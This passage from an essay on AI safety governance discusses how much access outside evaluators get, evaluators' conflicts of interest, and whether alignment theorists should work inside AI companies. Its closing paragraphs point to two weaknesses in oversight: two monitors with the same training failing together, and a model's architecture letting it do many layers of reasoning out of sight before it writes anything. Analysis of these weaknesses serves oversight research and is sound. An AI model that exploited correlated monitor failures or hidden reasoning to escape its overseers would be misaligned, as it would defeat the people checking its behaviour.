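OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according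 to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The companies' strongest objection is that broad access to a secret design would help a rival far more than one leaked paper. But the facts they most want to protect can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge a risk, as the architecture paper illustrates. A company that excludes architectures protects itself but prevents outsiders from checking that kind of danger.

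Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay Accenture directly. METR doesn't obviously have the same problem. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, though it didn't name the donors in its announcement.

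### Theorists employed elsewhere

A theorist at a university or nonprofit usually has no company secrets to protect, so she can post the off-switch proof on the day she finishes it. Public institutes may have their own rules, especially for staff who test unreleased models. Of the five arrangements, working outside companies has the longest record in alignment theory. University researchers corrected the prover-estimator theorem, for example, but in joint work of that kind a company still has a say over its own employees' part.

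Carlini seriously considered working outside the companies. He had several potential funders for a security nonprofit and briefly thought about applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he wanted to influence the design of advanced models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others. Finally, he could leave a company after two months, whereas a nonprofit or university post would have committed him for two or three years.

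His main reason applies much less to a theorist whose work doesn't need a model, though she too may want to influence what a company builds. His concern about commitment could apply to anyone. One answer is a temporary arrangement in the other direction, like Scott Aaronson's two years at OpenAI on leave from his university.

Anthropic made the companies' best objection in 2023. It argued that some serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that methods such as debate work only on large models. It also warned that people who theorize without experiments can focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. This is a good argument for having some safety researchers inside companies, but a less convincing one for employing every theorist there, since proving the main theorems about debate didn't require access to a large model.

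The objection is stronger for the monitoring paper. An outsider can't find a mistake in a company's plan unless the company publishes enough of it. She could publish a general warning that two monitors with the same training may fail together, and hope that someone inside the company recognises the problem.

She could treat the architecture paper similarly, by proving that a model that can run its L layers r times before writing a word can do L × r layers' worth of reasoning out of sight. A company employee could substitute the real values, say L = 100 and r = 30, without telling anyone what they were. An approved reader could then confirm publicly that the result applied to a real model. But the outsider would first have to think of a design that the company was keeping secret.
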